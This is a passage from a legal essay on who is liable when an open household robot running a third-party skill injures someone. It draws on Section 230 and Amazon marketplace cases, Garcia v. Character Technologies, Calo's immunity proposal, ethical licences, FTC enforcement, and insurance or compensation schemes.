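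Section 230 can protect a platform even when someone is put in physical danger. In Herrick v. Grindr (2019), a man sued after his former partner used fake dating profiles to send many strangers to his home and workplace. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his product liability claims because they depended on what another user had posted. But in Lemmon v. Snap (2021), another appeals court allowed the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed on photos and videos. Snap had designed the feature itself, so the claim did not treat the company as a publisher.

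Lawsuits over social media addiction rely on the same distinction. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the plaintiffs' main product liability theories concern features such as endless scrolling and missing age checks, not other people's posts. Likewise, Section 230 would not protect a platform maker from a claim that its robot's safety layer was too weak.

A claim against a store for distributing a bad skill is less certain. In Diep v. Apple (2024), an appeals court held that Section 230 protected Apple from most claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in its App Store. The decision is not binding precedent, but a robot store would cite it. The neighbour would cite Erie Insurance v. Amazon (2019), which concerned a headlamp that had set a house on fire. The appeals court held that Section 230 does not protect a company from a claim that it sold a defective product,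 because such a claim is not about publishing.

A skill is delivered as a file, as the wallet was, but it causes physical injury, as the headlamp did. The neighbour has the better argument, because nobody reads the skill or believes anything in it before the tea spills. A store might still win, particularly if it only listed the skill and the developer supplied it.

### Is a store a seller?

Section 230 matters only if the store would otherwise be liable. Strict liability normally applies to companies in the business of selling or distributing products, and courts have disagreed about whether Amazon sells the goods that other companies offer on its website.

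In Bolger v. Amazon (2020), a replacement laptop battery from a Hong Kong company exploded and burned a woman in California. Amazon had stored the battery, taken payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had been essential in bringing the battery to the customer. The next year, in Loomis v. Amazon, another California court extended this reasoning to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly to the customer.

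The Texas Supreme Court decided the other way in Amazon v. McMillan (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon stored and delivered the remote but never owned it, so under Texas law it was not a seller. The family could not find the actual seller, who was apparently in China. In a Pennsylvania case about a dog leash that blinded a woman in one eye, a federal appeals court ruled against Amazon and then agreed to reconsider. The parties settled before Pennsylvania's Supreme Court could rule on the question of state law.

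A robot store resembles Amazon in the California cases. It takes the payment, controls what the developer may offer and may be the only party the neighbour can find. Unlike Amazon, it also installs the product through its software. In Texas, the store could argue that the developer owns the skill throughout and only licenses it to the robot's owner. A scalded neighbour may therefore have a claim against the store in California but not in Texas.

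### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest American case on who answers for a skill is about a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and their former employer, Google. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). The court had to assume that everything Garcia alleged was true, so it decided only whether those facts could support a claim.

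The defendants argued that the app was a service and not a product. The court held that it was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than claims about ideas or expressions within it. The court relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a court had treated Lyft's app as a product. In that case, a Lyft driver had hit someone, and the injured person blamed the app's design for distracting the driver.

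This reasoning applies well to robot skills. The neighbour is complaining about how "carry hot drinks" moves the mug, not about any idea in it. A dance does express something, but if it injures a child, the force of the kick causes the injury. The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but the court was not prepared to accept this at such an early stage. Commands to a robot's elbow joint look even less like speech than a chatbot's output does.

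Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. But Garcia claimed that Google was a component supplier under section 5, because the model behind the app was invented and first built at Google. She also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing services that the app could not have existed without. The court held that these allegations were enough. It added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. By this reasoning, researchers who publish a method for planning an arm's path are not component suppliers just because the two-person firm adopts it.

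The ruling could affect companies that supply the language models inside robots. Suppose the skill "carry hot drinks" is a prompt for another company's model. If that company adapted the model to the robot and helped to build it in, an injured person could rely on *Garcia*. If it sold the robot maker the same access as everyone else, the case would be much weaker. Google's position was unusual. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Google also licensed the app's technology and rehired key engineers. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating any component of the app. Garcia's lawyer described the possibility of holding a company liable for supplying the digital infrastructure as historic.

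In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several similar ones. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Lawyers can therefore use the ruling as an argument, but it does not bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

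Congress could replace some of this uncertainty with a national rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, so it would do little for a company that sells robots to families. Supporters will have to reintroduce either bill if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

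### Calo's case for immunity

In *Open Robotics*, Calo argues that Congress should protect the makers of open robots from some of these lawsuits. He calls a robot open if it has no set purpose, runs software from anyone and lets people change its hardware, unlike a closed robot, whose maker fixes its function and allows no outside software or modifications.

Calo's argument starts with the personal computer, which became popular partly because outsiders wrote programs that the manufacturers had not thought of. Robots are expensive, so buyers want many uses for them, and thousands of developers will find more uses than one company can. In *The Need to Be Open*, a later article for a general audience, Calo recounts that Sony's robot dog AIBO could at first run only two programs, both written by Sony. Sony sued owners who hacked the dog and shared new programs for it, but released a development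 kit after a backlash.

PC makers also had a legal advantage that robot makers lack. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally hold buyers who lose only money or data to the terms of their contracts, and software contracts disclaim almost all liability. This is why people don't sue Microsoft when Word crashes and they lose a term paper. The rule does not apply to physical injuries. According to Calo, open robots are arguably the first technology that is as open as a PC and can also hurt people directly.

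When an open robot hurts someone, the legal outcome is hard to predict. The fault could be in the hardware, the operating system or any of several apps, and the maker can't warn people about uses that nobody has invented yet. Early users are likely to include elderly and disabled people, with whom a jury will sympathise, and the maker is likely to be the defendant with the most money. Calo expects investors to avoid open robots as a result. He predicts that one or more prominent lawsuits could push nearly every serious company towards closed robots, and that the United States would then fall behind countries where suing is harder.

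Congress has protected industries from lawsuits before. Section 230 allowed websites to publish users' posts without fear of being sued for each one, and Calo credits it with helping American internet companies succeed. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Even unsuccessful lawsuits had threatened the industry because they were expensive to defend against.

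Calo rejects blanket immunity because it would remove a reason to make robots safe. The article's example of immunity is a 1994 law that helped revive the small-aircraft industry. That law is narrower than Calo's description suggests, since it mainly bars claims over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old.

### What the immunity would cover

Under Calo's proposal, nobody could sue the maker of an open robot for an injury that resulted from the owner's chosen use (lawful or unlawful), from "nonproprietary software" the owner decided to run, or from the owner's changes to the hardware. If such a robot breaks a neighbour's fence while running another company's gardening software, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's maker.

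The word "nonproprietary" does not seem to cover "carry hot drinks", which belongs to the firm that sells it. Calo probably means any software that is not the robot maker's own, since he elsewhere refers to third-party software and welcomes proprietary programs on open robots.

The maker would remain liable if the robot had no added hardware and ran only the maker's software. Skill developers would get no immunity because, Calo argues, they usually write software for a particular purpose and so can better anticipate what might go wrong. The immunity would be temporary, and Congress could reconsider it once personal robots were common and the industry had safety standards.

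An earlier post, *Robotics & The Law* (Calo, 2009), suggested considering a further immunity, for harm caused by safety features, because a young industry might not survive lawsuits like those over airbags that injured passengers. This could cover an emergency stop that makes a robot spill tea on the neighbour.

The table applies the 2011 proposal to variants of the accident.

| What caused the injury | Could the neighbour sue the platform maker? |
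|---|---|
| The robot fell over while running only its maker's software | Yes |
| "Carry hot drinks" moved the mug too fast, and the robot was sound | No |
| The owner fitted a home-made gripper, which dropped the mug | No |
| The owner programmed the robot to attack intruders, and it attacked the neighbour | No |
| The robot's own camera system misjudged the position of the neighbour's hand during the skill | Probably, if the neighbour could clearly show this |
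| An emergency stop threw the tea | Probably, unless Congress also exempted safety features |
| The skill was too fast and the robot's safety layer was too weak | Unclear |

The last row is probably the most common kind of case, and the article gives two different tests for it. In one sentence, the injured person can recover if negligent platform design "entirely" caused the damage. In another, the person need only show that the problem was "clearly related" to the platform's design.

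Suppose a court finds the platform maker 70% responsible for the weak safety layer and the firm 30% responsible for the fast skill. If the neighbour's losses are $60,000 and the firm has no money, the neighbour gets nothing under the "entirely" test. Florida law currently divides liability by share of fault, so the neighbour would get $42,000 from the platform maker there. Under the EU's joint liability, the platform maker would owe the whole amount if the skill came from its own store. A law based on Calo's proposal would need to use the "clearly related" test, or platform makers could escape liability for bad safety layers whenever someone else had also made a mistake.

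Calo also leaves it to later work to define exactly which robots would qualify as open, but one criterion is that the robot does not discriminate between pieces of software. A platform that runs only skills its maker has tested might therefore lose the immunity, while one that runs anything would keep it. That would penalize makers for testing skills. Section 230 avoids this problem for websites by also protecting them when they remove harmful material, and a law for robots would need a similar provision.

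### Who would bear the loss

The comparison with guns and websites supports a narrower immunity than the one Calo proposes. The 2005 law protects gun makers mainly from lawsuits over criminal or unlawful misuse, and people can still sue over many defects in the gun. The victim of a libel on a website can sue the person who posted it, but an owner who asks a robot for tea has neither broken the law nor misused the robot.

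Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (2016) has the same weakness. It argues that the law should hold "troublemakers" responsible instead of the companies whose general-purpose devices they use. Its examples are breaches of cybersecurity, privacy and copyright. The tea accident may involve no troublemaker, only a small firm that did not test enough. Calo's own later work also weakens the analogy with websites. The abstract of *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* states that robotics has different essential qualities from the internet and will therefore raise distinct legal issues.

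If the firm that wrote the skill can't pay, immunity for the platform maker leaves the injured person with the whole loss. Calo warns that seeing injured people go uncompensated could discourage the use of open robots as much as lawsuits would. His proposal therefore also includes insurance for robot owners, though the 2011 article only suggests that lawmakers consider it, while its proposal for immunity is fairly definite. If Congress passed only the immunity, injured people would in effect subsidise the robot industry.

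Immunity would also give the maker less reason to build a good safety layer, just as a store that is never liable has no financial reason to review skills. Customers could still demand better protection, but the person injured is often a visitor who did not buy the robot.

Calo replies that regulation, reputation and conscience also encourage safety, and cites a dispute among legal scholars about how much product liability adds. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2010 that it probably adds little for widely sold products, while Goldberg and Zipursky criticised their evidence. Polinsky and Shavell may be right about an established product such as a car, which has official crash tests and decades of accident data, but household humanoids have neither yet, so liability matters more for them.

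The prediction that uncertainty about liability would keep companies from opening their robots has not come true so far. When Calo was still calling for immunity in *The Need to Be Open*, a robot app store already existed, with Calo as an adviser, and iRobot had shown a robot designed for other companies' apps. Unitree, Hugging Face and the American company OpenMind have since opened stores without waiting for Congress to protect them.

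These launches do not show what would happen after a large verdict, though. Calo predicted the effect of a prominent lawsuit, and no such case over a downloaded skill has tested his prediction. Still, the launches make it reasonable to wait for evidence that lawsuits are closing platforms before taking away injured people's claims. Calo objects that an industry may collapse before Congress acts, as small-aircraft manufacturing nearly did. But those manufacturers had faced many years of claims over planes already in use, so Congress would probably have some warning.

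### Licences that restrict what people do

Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, proposed a way to divide responsibility without new legislation. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Cooper's Ethical Robot License would attach conditions to open robot designs and code. Users could not turn a robot into a weapon, give it the ability to defend itself, or use it for certain police work, such as interrogation. Designers would have to leave data collection off unless people agreed to it. Anyone who modified a robot would record the changes in a central database.

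The database would be the most useful part for the neighbour. It would show who wrote the skill and which version the robot was running, two of the hardest facts to establish after an accident. A licence can also take effect as soon as a developer attaches it. Cooper later developed the idea in a chapter of *Robot Law* on limiting liability through a "sufficiently and selectively open" licence.

At the conference, Brad Templeton objected that open-source communities value the freedom to use, change and share technology, and might reject a licence that restricts that freedom. This objection has proved less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2013. More than 35,000 models on Hugging Face had adopted OpenRAIL licences, which restrict how people may use a model, by the time Lancaster University's *AI*, an article in favour of such licences, appeared. Technology and Society's *Can Open Source Licenses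 Help Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* explains that newer ethical licences are meant to let developers prevent uses they disagree with.

Cooper agreed that a licence cannot physically stop anyone from breaking it. For ordinary accidents, a bigger problem is that the bans target people with bad intentions. A ban on weapons does not stop a firm from testing its skill only with empty mugs. A licence could instead require tests and insurance, but the neighbour is not a party to it and might be unable to enforce it. A licence also does not provide money to pay for an injury. In the EU, restrictions on use could make a hobbyist lose the exemption for free and open-source software.

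### A regulator that can act before an injury

A public agency could act against unsafe platforms without waiting for injured people to sue. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, should take the lead. Congress has given the FTC broad power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it does not need a new law for each new technology.

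The FTC has already used this power against physical dangers. It took action against the sellers of an exercise device called the Gut Buster for not properly warning buyers that its spring could snap and injure people. It also acted against a company that distributed free razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. Under the rules on deception, the FTC could easily act against a store that advertises its skills as "safety tested" without testing them.

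Hartzog also describes a theory that could reach platform makers, under which the FTC has sometimes acted against companies that gave others the means to cause harm. One such company ran a website for creating and sending cheques without verifying that customers had the right to use the bank accounts they named. A robot platform that lets any skill switch off obstacle avoidance could be unfair for a similar reason. The neighbour could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and the FTC would not have to identify which line of code caused the mug to tip. But it would have to weigh the harm against the benefits of keeping the platform open.

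The FTC has used this theory only occasionally, and Hartzog expects it to be used against robot companies only in extreme cases. The article raises the question of whether companies can design open robots without incurring such liability, but does not answer it. The FTC also has no authority over non-profit organisations or over consumers who harm each other outside business, so it may be unable to act over a hobbyist's free skill. Hartzog expects the Consumer Product Safety Commission to become involved if robots start injuring people. That agency may be better suited to the tea case, since its main job is preventing injuries from consumer products.

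Enforcement also does little for someone already hurt. The FTC can order a company to change its product, but its cases do not replace a claim for medical bills and lost earnings. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder for the agency to obtain money for consumers. Hartzog's proposal would therefore work better alongside liability than in place of it.

### One defendant for every claim

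The opposite of Calo's proposal is to send every claim to the platform maker, even if someone else wrote the faulty software. Lawyers call this channelling, and the best-known example is nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant must have insurance and is normally the only party liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it.

Channelling liability to the platform maker would be simple for the neighbour. There would be one defendant, and nobody would have to pay an expert to separate the skill's mistakes from the robot's. The maker could spread the cost over robot prices or store fees, and it would have a strong reason to build a safety layer that works against bad skills. Small developers could publish without risking bankruptcy.

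The same protection could make those developers careless. If the two-person firm never has to pay for a spill, it gains little from testing with full mugs, unless the platform maker can recover money from it or exclude it from the store. If the platform maker goes bankrupt, strict channelling also leaves the neighbour worse off than joint liability would, because there is nobody else to sue.

Channelling is hardest to justify for sideloaded skills. A nuclear operator decides which parts go into its plant, but a robot maker does not choose what owners copy onto their robots from a public repository. If the maker had to pay for all the harm that software caused, closing the platform would be the obvious way to limit its costs, as Calo fears. Channelling makes more sense for skills from the maker's own store, where it can set conditions and charge fees. For those skills, the EU's joint liability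 already gives the neighbour most of the benefit of channelling without protecting careless developers.

### Compulsory insurance or a fund

Insurance could pay the neighbour whoever was at fault, even if the skill came from a hobbyist. Calo suggests encouraging or requiring owners to have it, as the law commonly does for cars. The amount of cover would depend on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, and on what the owner planned to do with it. A small entertainment robot might need hardly any, while a security robot that patrols a car park would need a lot. Children, pets or frequent visitors in the home could also increase the amount.

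As Calo admits, an open robot keeps changing after the owner buys the policy. The owner might insure a robot that folds towels and then download a skill for carrying boiling water. Modern stores make this problem easier to solve than it was in 2011. The store could add a small premium to each risky skill and install the skill only after the owner had paid. The insurer would still not learn about sideloaded skills, so a compulsory policy would have to cover visitors' injuries from those skills too, and every owner would have to pay something for that risk.

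Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the insured person is liable, so an injured neighbour might get nothing from the policy of an owner who wasn't careless. To change that, lawmakers would have to make owners liable without fault or require a policy that pays injured visitors directly. Either rule would be a considerable burden on a family that followed all the instructions, although the insurer would normally bear the cost of an accident.

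A compensation fund avoids the question of fault. The United States has used one for vaccines since the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it prevents, pays for the fund. People with certain injuries must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, and they need not prove that the vaccine was defective. In return, manufacturers have substantial protection from lawsuits. Calo mentions this protection as an example of immunity that encourages a needed product, but the fund is what makes it acceptable to injured people.

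A similar exchange could work for open robots, with a levy on each robot paying for the fund. Without accident data, however, the levy would be as hard to set as an insurance premium. A flat levy would also charge the maker of a safe robot as much as the maker of a dangerous one. The fund could instead charge more for models and skills that cause more accidents, and recover its payments from any company that ignored a known danger.

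A fund for every robot injury would be a large programme for a product that few households own. A smaller fund, like the compensation schemes that the EU directive allows, could cover only people whom other rules leave uncompensated. Platform makers that allow sideloading could finance it, since openness makes their robots worth more to buyers. They would then help pay for injuries that result from openness without being liable in court for every program an owner installs.
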